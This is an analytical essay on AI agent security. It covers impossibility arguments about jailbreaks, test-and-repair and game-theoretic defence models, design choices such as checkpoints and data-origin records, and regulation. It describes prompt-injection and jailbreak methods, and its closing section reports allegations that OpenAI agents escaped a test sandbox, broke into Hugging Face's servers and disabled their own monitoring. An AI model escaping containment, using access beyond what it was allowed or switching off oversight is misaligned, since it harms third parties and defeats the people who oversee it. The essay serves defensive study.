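Suppose a bank's assistant has an allowed list of 200 fixed, harmless requests, such as "show my balance", and refuses everything else. No banned prompt gets through, but some statements about the refused prompts are still unprovable. The theorem therefore holds for a system that has no jailbreak, so it can't show that every system has one.

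Another problem is that the search program has to go through every banned prompt up to a given length, so it must be able to identify banned prompts. Any program that can do that is already a perfect filter. Vassilev could repair the proof by having the program search all texts instead, but then the result would have nothing to do with whether a prompt is banned.

Vassilev also gives a version for real models, which accept only a limited amount of text. One case in that proof assumes that short programs can output all the banned prompts. The statement in step 2 is then false for every prompt. Vassilev counts the checker's failure to confirm it as support for the theorem, but a checker is supposed to reject false statements.

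Evans's construction can yield a sounder result, at least for an agent that can run any code with unlimited time and memory. If the agent obeys the prompt "Run this program, and when it finishes, email the customer list to this address," the harm occurs only if the program finishes, and no filter can predict that for every program. Any filter must therefore let some harmful prompts through or refuse some harmless ones. A maker who is willing to refuse harmless prompts can still stop all the harmful ones, for example by never letting the agent run a program and then send email.

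That choice limits what a system can do, and here Vassilev's view deserves more weight. A general chatbot has to deal with ordinary language, which is often ambiguous, and it would be almost useless if it accepted only 200 requests. In one of his examples, a user asks how people break the encryption that banks use. The user could be interested in history, studying cryptography or planning an attack, and a filter may have no way to tell. The adaptive attacks that broke twelve published defences are better evidence for Vassilev's practical conclusion than the theorem is.

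NIST reports in a June 2026 statement that he wants developers to keep searching for new adversarial prompts rather than wait for attacks, keep updating their guardrails, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding new exploits too expensive for attackers.

A broader survey, *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), has a similar weakness. It groups the theorems of Rice, Gödel and Chaitin together and concludes that such results "deny 100%-guarantees for security". The theorems do rule out a method that certifies every possible system, but some properties of particular systems can still be guaranteed. Brcic and Yampolskiy also warn that some impossibility theorems rest on implicit assumptions that limit where they apply.

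### Testing and repairing in rounds

In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) reply to Vassilev that even if every fixed defence misses some attack, the defender can keep changing the defence. They accept his theorem without testing its proof, but point out that every defence can miss some attack without any single attack getting past every defence. Suppose the attacks are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the defence in round *t* blocks the first *t* of them. The defence is always incomplete, but attack 50 fails from round 50 onwards.

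They first consider a fixed list of *N* attacks. In each round, testing finds any given unrepaired attack with a chance of at least *e*, whatever happened before. The defender repairs every attack that testing finds, and later updates never undo a repair. An attack then survives *t* rounds with a chance of at most (1 − *e*)ᵗ. The chance that at least one of the *N* attacks survives is at most the sum of their individual chances:

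chance that any attack remains ≤ *N* × (1 − *e*)ᵗ

To bring this down to a chosen level *d*, it is enough to run

*t* = ln(*N*/*d*) / *e*

rounds, rounded up. With 1,000 attacks, a 1% chance of finding each one per round and a 5% risk of missing any, the result is ln(20,000)/0.01, or 991 rounds. The table shows how the number changes while *d* stays at 5%.

| Attacks (*N*) | Chance of finding each one per round (*e*) | Rounds that are enough |
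|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 991 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 1,682 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9,904 |

The number of testing rounds needed rises by only about 70% when there are a thousand times as many attacks (*N*), but about tenfold when the chance of discovering each one (*e*) falls to a tenth. Long lists of attacks are harder to cover than this suggests, because *e* usually falls as *N* grows. To give each attack a 1% chance of discovery, the first round has to find ten attacks on average if there are 1,000, and 10,000 if there are a million. A prompt injection can be worded in far more than a million ways, so no testing team could give each wording a 1% chance.

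A repair that covers a whole family of attacks helps much more than one that stops a single attack. Majumdar and Chavan consider a tester who tries one attack at random in each round. With 1,000 attacks and a separate repair for each, their formula gives an average of about 7,485 rounds to repair them all. If the attacks belong to ten equal families and one repair closes a whole family, the average is about 29. A parameterised query has this advantage over a filter that blocks malicious strings one at a time. If repairs sometimes fail, the defender needs more rounds but will still finish eventually, as long as each discovery has some minimum chance of leading to a successful repair.

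### When the list of attacks keeps growing

New abilities make new attacks possible, as longer inputs did with many-shot jailbreaking. Majumdar and Chavan show that, under similar assumptions, the defender will still eventually repair each attack on a growing list. But the whole list may never be repaired at any one time. Suppose one new attack becomes possible each round, and testing has a 1% chance per round of finding each open attack. Each attack then stays open for about 100 rounds on average, so after a long time there will typically be about 100 open attacks, and an attacker needs only one.

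Testing also has to continue. If the chance of finding a particular attack falls over successive rounds from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the tester will eventually find it. If the chances are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, there is a 50% chance that the tester never finds it. A company can therefore test indefinitely and still miss an attack if it cuts back too quickly on testing the area where the attack is.

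For a new attack class, *e* may be zero from the start. Suppose a test program sends an agent thousands of hostile emails and checks only the text of the agent's replies. The program can't find a leak through the timing of those replies. Running the same tests for another year wouldn't help, and the guarantee doesn't apply to that attack. Someone first has to think of a test that could reveal the leak.

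Majumdar and Chavan also count real incidents as a way of finding attacks, which supports part of Grossman's argument. A breach may be the first evidence of an attack class that no test could express, and the defender can then repair the flaw. But the guarantee doesn't cover the damage from that first breach.

The assumption that repairs last is also doubtful. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, was worse than its predecessor at resisting instructions in pasted text. Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing list of known attacks that every new version must block, and a second list of harmless requests that it must allow. Without the second list, a filter could pass by refusing everything. They built a small version of this check in the proof-checking language Lean. The check can show that a new version still blocks the listed attacks, but not that it blocks similar ones.

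### Paying for discovery or repair

The second half of Majumdar and Chavan's paper is about spending on defense. A defender can pay to find a flaw before an attacker does, or to repair the system faster after a break-in. The attacker sees what the defender has bought before deciding how much effort to make, an arrangement economists call a Stackelberg game.

The attacker gives up if

*m* × *μ* ≥ *v* × *r* / *c*

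where *m* is the rate at which the defender finds flaws and *μ* is the rate at which the defender repairs a compromised system. On the attacker's side, *v* is the gain per unit of time inside the system, *r* is how productive each unit of effort is, and *c* is what it costs. Faster repair discourages attacks because a successful attacker has less time to profit.

In the paper's main example, *v* is 4 and everything else is 1. The left side is then 1 and the right side is 4, so attacking is worthwhile, and the attacker finds the flaw first half the time. The defender could remove the incentive to attack by doubling both *m* and *μ*, or by quadrupling either one.

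When discovery and repair are both expensive, a defender loses less overall by accepting some break-ins than by paying to stop every attack. Repair is especially valuable when attacks are cheap. In one example, where each unit of attacking effort costs 0.25, Majumdar and Chavan compared a defender who could invest only in discovery with one who could invest in both. Each had a 58% chance of a break-in, but the attacker held control for an average of 0.58 time units against the first defender and 0.25 against the second.

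These numbers illustrate the model and don't come from real attacks. The model also assumes that losses grow steadily while the attacker is in the system. This may be reasonable for a hijacked server, but an attacker who copies a customer database in the first minute still has it after the repair, so the model probably overstates the benefit of fast repair for data theft.

Majumdar and Chavan treat the attacker's gain as fixed, but a designer can reduce it by restricting what a hijacked agent can reach. In their main example, reducing *v* from 4 to 1 would make the two sides of the condition equal, so the attacker would have no reason to attack, even if the defender spent nothing more on discovery or repair.

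## What has to be decided early, and what can be added later?

Designers have to decide early on anything that would be hard to change after release. For an AI agent, this mostly means what the agent can reach, what records the software keeps and where it checks the agent's actions. They can make these decisions without knowing how anyone will attack. Filters, detection rules and retraining can mostly wait, because they are easier to change and work better once somebody has seen the attack.

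### Two tests for each decision

The ratings below are judgements, since nobody has measured these costs for AI agents.

| Decision | Cost of changing it after release | Does it require knowing the attack? | When to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which data and tools share one agent | High, because users come to rely on the combination | No | Early |
| Whether the software records where data came from | High, because older data has no record | No | Early |
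| Whether every action passes one checkpoint | Low if the agent already calls all its tools through one interface, otherwise high | No | Early |
| Whether the owner can revoke access and replace components | High if many agents share a key or depend on one model | No | Early |
| Whether to release the model's weights | Nobody can reverse it | No | Before release |
| Which rules the checkpoint applies | Low | Partly | Strict rules early, revised later |
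| Filters and detection rules | Low | Mostly yes | Later |
| Retraining the model | Moderate, and it can weaken other defences | Partly | Later, and repeatedly |

Suppose a company gives one assistant its customer records, a web browser and outgoing email. Before release, the company could easily split these between two agents, so that the one reading strangers' web pages never sees the records. A year later, the sales team has built its daily work around an assistant that both browses the web and reads the records. The split may still be simple to engineer, but it would now take away something the sales team relies on.

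Records of origin are even harder to add late. If the assistant has saved 50,000 notes in its long-term memory without recording which came from employees and which from web pages, the company can label new notes, but it can't reliably recover the origin of the old ones. The company then has to delete the old notes or treat them all as untrusted.

Revoking access also takes preparation. If forty agents share one database password, the company can't cut off a hijacked agent without stopping the other thirty-nine. Giving each agent its own short-lived credentials avoids this, and the designer only has to expect that some agent will eventually misbehave, without knowing how.

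The choice of a file format can be an early security decision too. In *Thinking about the security of AI systems* (August 2023), the NCSC's Martin R warned about Pickle, a Python format that many developers used to save models. Opening a Pickle file can run any code hidden in it. Developers could scan the files, though a scanner might miss the most sophisticated attacks. Or they could switch to a format such as safetensors, which stores the model's numbers without executable code. Martin R also advised putting fixed rules on top of a model to block damaging actions, whatever the model had read.

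Some decisions are hard to change later but require knowing the attack in advance. Processor designers would have had to know about Spectre to see that work the processor had discarded could leak secrets, and no one could replace all the affected chips. In such cases, designers can at most make the component replaceable or protect it with something replaceable.

### Releasing a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can keep a copy that the developer can't update or withdraw. A safer version reaches only the people who choose to install it, so anyone who wants to exploit the old model's weaknesses can keep using the old model.

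Safety training offers little protection once a model's weights are released, because anyone who holds them can train the model further. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, using one graphics processor and under $200. A developer who plans to release weights therefore has to make some decisions earlier, when choosing the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues left text related to biological weapons out of a model's training data. The model then resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on that subject, though it could still use the information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

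Releasing weights also has benefits, including for security. Researchers could develop and test SecOPD only because they could retrain an open model, and a company that builds an agent on an open model can still harden its own checkpoint at any time. But once the weights are public, the developer can't restrict what other people do with their copies. A developer who is unsure can therefore offer the model as an online service first and publish the weights later.

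### Is deciding early really cheaper?

When Lai and Spring compare AI shortcuts to a high-interest credit card, they draw on an old belief that late fixes cost far more than early ones. Much of the evidence goes back to Barry Boehm, whose 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* collected figures from large projects. In those projects, correcting a requirements mistake after delivery could cost about 100 times as much as correcting it at the start.

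That ratio is less reliable than its popularity suggests. Boehm and Victor Basili wrote in 2001 that it was closer to 5 to 1 for small, non-critical systems. They added that good architecture could reduce the ratio even in large systems by confining changes to small parts of the program. Another popular version is credited to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute", but Laurent Bossavit traced it to training course notes and found no published study behind it.

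Tim Menzies and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2017), using records from 171 software projects. Problems that developers fixed in later phases did not consistently take much more effort than those they fixed soon after making the mistake. But the teams all followed the same disciplined method, and the study measured only developers' time, not what customers spend on installing an update or what they lose if an attack comes before the update.

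These studies can't tell a maker of AI agents what ratio to expect, but a simple calculation shows why the ratio matters. Let *E* be the cost of building in a protection early and *L* the cost of adding it late. Let *p* be the probability that it turns out to be needed, and *D* the damage that attackers would then do before the late fix. Building it early is cheaper on average if

*E* < *p* × (*L* + *D*)

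Leaving aside the damage from an attack, if adding a protection later costs 100 times as much as building it early, it is worth building early when the chance of needing it is above 1%. If adding it later costs 5 times as much, the chance has to be above 20%. If adding it later costs no more, waiting is at least as good, and Grossman's advice is most useful in that case.

Counting the damage attackers would do before a late fix lowers the threshold for building a protection early. Suppose, with invented figures, that a protection costs $20,000 early and $100,000 late. On engineering costs alone, building it early is cheaper on average if the chance of needing it is above 20%. If attackers would also do $900,000 of damage before the fix, that threshold falls to 2%. A team that looks only at its own engineering costs would wait too long whenever the chance is between 2% and 20%.

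### Why internet routing was so hard to repair

Late changes are especially difficult when many independent organisations have to make them. The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks that announce to one another which addresses they can reach. Engineers wrote the first version of the routing protocol for these announcements in 1989 and included no way for a network to check whether an announcement was true.

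In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route to YouTube's addresses. The announcement spread beyond the country, and much of the world's traffic to YouTube went to Pakistan for about two hours.

Engineers published the main standards for a repair in 2012 and 2013. The owner of a block of addresses signs a record that names the network allowed to announce them, and other networks can reject announcements that don't match. The signed records didn't cover half of the routes in the older and more widely used address system until 2024. Networks had little incentive to take part, because signing a record protects its owner only if other networks check it, and each network pays for its own checking. The repair is also partial, since an attacker can still announce a false path that ends at the right network. A 2017 standard addresses this,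 but almost nobody has deployed it.

Email had a similar gap because its original design let anyone put any address in the "from" line. Engineers added several ways to check the sender, but adoption was patchy until Google and Yahoo began requiring them of bulk senders in February 2024. They handle so much mail that senders could hardly refuse. Telephone networks once carried their control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so callers could forge the signals. The industry eventually moved the signals to a separate channel, as Narisetty and colleagues recount.

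Chrome's Site Isolation was also a big change, but one company controlled the code and could deliver the change as an update. A company that runs its own agent is in the same position. Agents from different companies that exchange messages may become more like internet routing, which no single company controls. If their shared protocols have no place to record where text came from, thousands of makers will have to agree on one later.

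### Adding a checkpoint to an existing agent

Checkpoints for agents are evidence against the claim that security must come first, because some can be added later. Narisetty and colleagues looked at which designs a company can add to an agent it already uses. Progent can run as a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools that checks each tool call and then forwards or refuses it. This requires no changes to the agent's code. FORGE, another checker, also works with an unmodified agent.

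Other designs require much more work:

- With CaMeL, developers have to rewrite the agent.
- With FIDES, they have to adopt its planner.
- The dual LLM pattern requires a rebuild.
- Conseca, which writes its rules from trusted information about the task, requires them to separate planning from execution.

Narisetty and colleagues therefore consider adding a checkpoint to existing agents a solved problem, at least in prototypes.

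A company may be able to add a proxy without rebuilding its agents from nothing, but the proxy works only if every action goes through it. If an agent has a command line and its own copy of a password, it can contact a database directly, and a proxy in front of its official tools won't intercept the request. The company would first have to find and close those other routes, and how many there are depends on choices the original designers made.

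A proxy also lacks the information to enforce some useful rules. When it receives a request to send an email, it can check the address against a list, but it can't determine whether the model took the address from the user's request or from a hostile calendar entry. Narisetty and colleagues describe tracking the origin of data without access to the model's internals as an open question, because the model may mix trusted and untrusted text before it writes the tool call. Developers can therefore add an action checkpoint later, but they probably need to build in a record of data origins early.

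Adding the proxy also requires more computation while the agent runs. In their test, agents with Progent needed about fifteen times as many language model calls per task, because a model wrote and updated the rules. Fixed rules written by people would avoid most of the extra calls.

### Designing parts to be replaced

Cryptographers have long had to plan for attacks they can't predict. HAWK failed despite two years of expert review, and algorithms in wide use may fail too. The usual answer is cryptographic agility, which NIST defines as "the capabilities needed to replace and adapt cryptographic algorithms" while a system stays secure and keeps running. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's current guidance. *Crypto Agility Goes from Buzzword to Blueprint* (2025) quotes it as calling agility "a key practice that should be adopted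 at all levels".

In a typical agile system, replacing a signature algorithm takes four steps:

1. The program asks a library to "sign this message" without naming an algorithm, so engineers can change the library alone.
2. Each signature carries a label that identifies its algorithm.
3. For a while, the system accepts both the old and the new algorithm.
4. Administrators switch the old one off.

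Skipping the last step is dangerous. In 2015 researchers described FREAK, an attack that made some browsers and websites fall back on deliberately weak encryption left over from US export rules of the 1990s, even though both supported much stronger encryption.

Agility also depends on how much space a system reserves. A common digital signature today takes 64 bytes, while one from the middle-strength version of the new standard ML-DSA takes 3,309. If engineers fixed the size of a database field or network message at 64 bytes, they have to change much more than the algorithm. They could have left room without knowing about quantum attacks if they had expected to replace the algorithm someday.

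Even so, replacement is rarely quick. A notice for NIST's earlier draft, *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility*, describes a typical change of algorithm as costly, slow and disruptive. For example, NIST approved AES in 2001 as a better cipher than Triple DES, which applies the old DES cipher three times. But it let organisations keep encrypting with Triple DES until the end of 2023.

AI developers can borrow the idea, within limits. A company can put a model behind an interface so that it can switch models when somebody finds a serious weakness. But a replacement model is harder to check than a new signature algorithm, which has an exact specification that engineers can test against. The new model may behave differently in thousands of ways and be weaker in some, as Claude Opus 5.5 was with pasted instructions. Companies therefore need to test a replacement on their own tasks. It also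 helps to keep the limits on tools outside the model, so that they stay in force during the switch.

### Repairing jailbreaks quickly

A filter that runs beside a model is easier to replace than the model itself. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Alwin Peng and colleagues tested how much this can help. They watched for new jailbreaks, had a language model generate many similar examples and trained the filter on them, rather than trying to build a filter that would stop every jailbreak. After they had seen just one example of each jailbreak strategy, the attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on jailbreaks of the same kinds and more than 15 on jailbreaks that differed more from the examples.

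Developers have since used the method. When Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described generating imitations of newly discovered jailbreaks and training new filters on them. By September 2026, its filters could also pass a suspicious request to an older model, so the company could restrict a new model's answers without retraining or withdrawing it.

This is the best case for adding security afterwards, because the repair takes little work, one company can make it for all its users at once, and an example of a real attack greatly improves it. Much ordinary software lacks these advantages, which is partly why so few of the flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model found had fixes by May.

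Rapid repair depends on some earlier decisions, though. The developer needs monitoring to see the attack, and it must be able to change the filter, which it can't do on copies of the model that others have downloaded. An attacker who uses a jailbreak once and keeps it secret may also never give the developer an example to learn from. The testing-and-repair model has the same weakness, because it doesn't guarantee protection against attacks that testing can't find.

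### Spending on losses that have already happened

Grossman supports his advice to spend on observed losses by comparing security to bank robbery. In his view, banks solve robbery by making it not worth the risk, without fortifying every branch.

Protections that depend on guessing the attack are better added later. A company that had spent its budget on one of the twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* would have gained little from it. Filters are better value once the company knows what they have to catch.

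But his advice to constrain and instrument dangerous paths is mostly advice about design. Banks deter robbery partly by keeping little cash at the counter and using time-delay safes, and they put both measures in place before any robbery happens. Similarly, a company has to decide in advance that its agent can't send money without approval.

Instrumenting those paths means recording what happens on them, which also has to start before the attack. If the software didn't log which documents an agent had read, investigators may never find out which one hijacked it, and the company then wouldn't know what to fix. Fast adaptation, which Grossman considers the decisive advantage, therefore depends on early decisions about records and replaceable parts.

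Loss data are also a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of a breach that would cost $500 million. Its expected loss is $5 million a year, but the chance of no such breach in five years is 0.99⁵, or about 95%, so its records will probably show a loss of zero. Pooling data from 200 similar companies helps, because about two such breaches would occur each year and all 200 companies could learn from them. But pooling can't help with a disaster that hasn't happened to anyone yet.

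Even when a company understands how a breach happened, the lesson may come too late to be useful. A hospital can repair the system that leaked its patients' records, but it can't make the records private again. If a single failure could kill people or bankrupt the company, average losses are the wrong basis for its decisions, and it has to limit the possible damage before it has any losses to study.

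### What the rules require before and after release

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) divides a maker's duties in roughly the same way. It covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, and its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027. Makers must release products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", so they don't have to remove flaws nobody has found. But they must also ship secure default settings, limit the product's attack surface (the places where an attacker can try to get in) and reduce the impact of an incident, all of which they can do without knowing the attack.

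After release, makers must fix vulnerabilities without delay and, where feasible, deliver security updates separately from new features. They must normally support a product this way for at least five years. Makers that break the essential requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Makers have had to report attacks since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Once they learn that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, they have 24 hours to give an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) adds that a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These reports will provide more of the evidence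 that Grossman wants defenders to use.

These rules are hard to apply to prompt injection, a well-known weakness that nobody can remove from the model. The act ties its requirements to an assessment of the product's risks, so the more plausible reading is that makers must keep attackers from doing serious harm through the weakness. Under that reading, an agent that can't send or delete anything would have a much better claim to comply than one with full access to a mailbox. A very strict reading of "known exploitable vulnerabilities" might bar most agents from sale.

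The act also covers only some AI services. If a company sells an app that can't perform one of its functions without the company's own online model, the act covers both. It does not cover cloud services that another company designed and runs independently, and many chatbots that people use only through a website probably fall outside it too.

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European standards organisation ETSI, is more specific to AI. Nine of its 13 principles concern design and development, one deployment, two maintenance and one the disposal of data and models. Although most of the principles apply before release, the maintenance principles call for regular updates and for monitoring the system's behaviour, so work continues afterwards. In its announcement, ETSI (2026) names indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI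 apart from traditional software.

California's suit against OpenAI raises the question of what a maker should have foreseen. According to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI said its agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers in July. Several states wrote in a letter to OpenAI, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), that the agent had earlier escaped the test environment through a software vulnerability and reached the internet.

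Attorney General Rob Bonta nevertheless calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. The state can argue this without showing that OpenAI could have predicted the particular flaw, because it says the company knew the models were dangerous and tested them in an environment they could break out of.

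Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports two allegations that would strengthen the state's case if true. OpenAI officials allegedly told the state that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the company allegedly ignored obvious signs of an escape in the weeks before the attack. Bonta also said, according to the Associated Press, that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to switch off monitoring. A monitor that an agent can disable fails Anderson's 1972 requirement that it resist tampering.

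OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. This may help OpenAI argue that it behaved no worse than others, but it also makes it harder to call the danger unforeseeable.

The attack happened during testing, so waiting until just before release to make some of these decisions would have been too late. An agent that can break into other companies' servers needs a secure boundary from its first test. The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations. If a court accepts the state's reasoning, a developer won't be able to defend itself simply by showing that nobody had known about the flaw its agents used.
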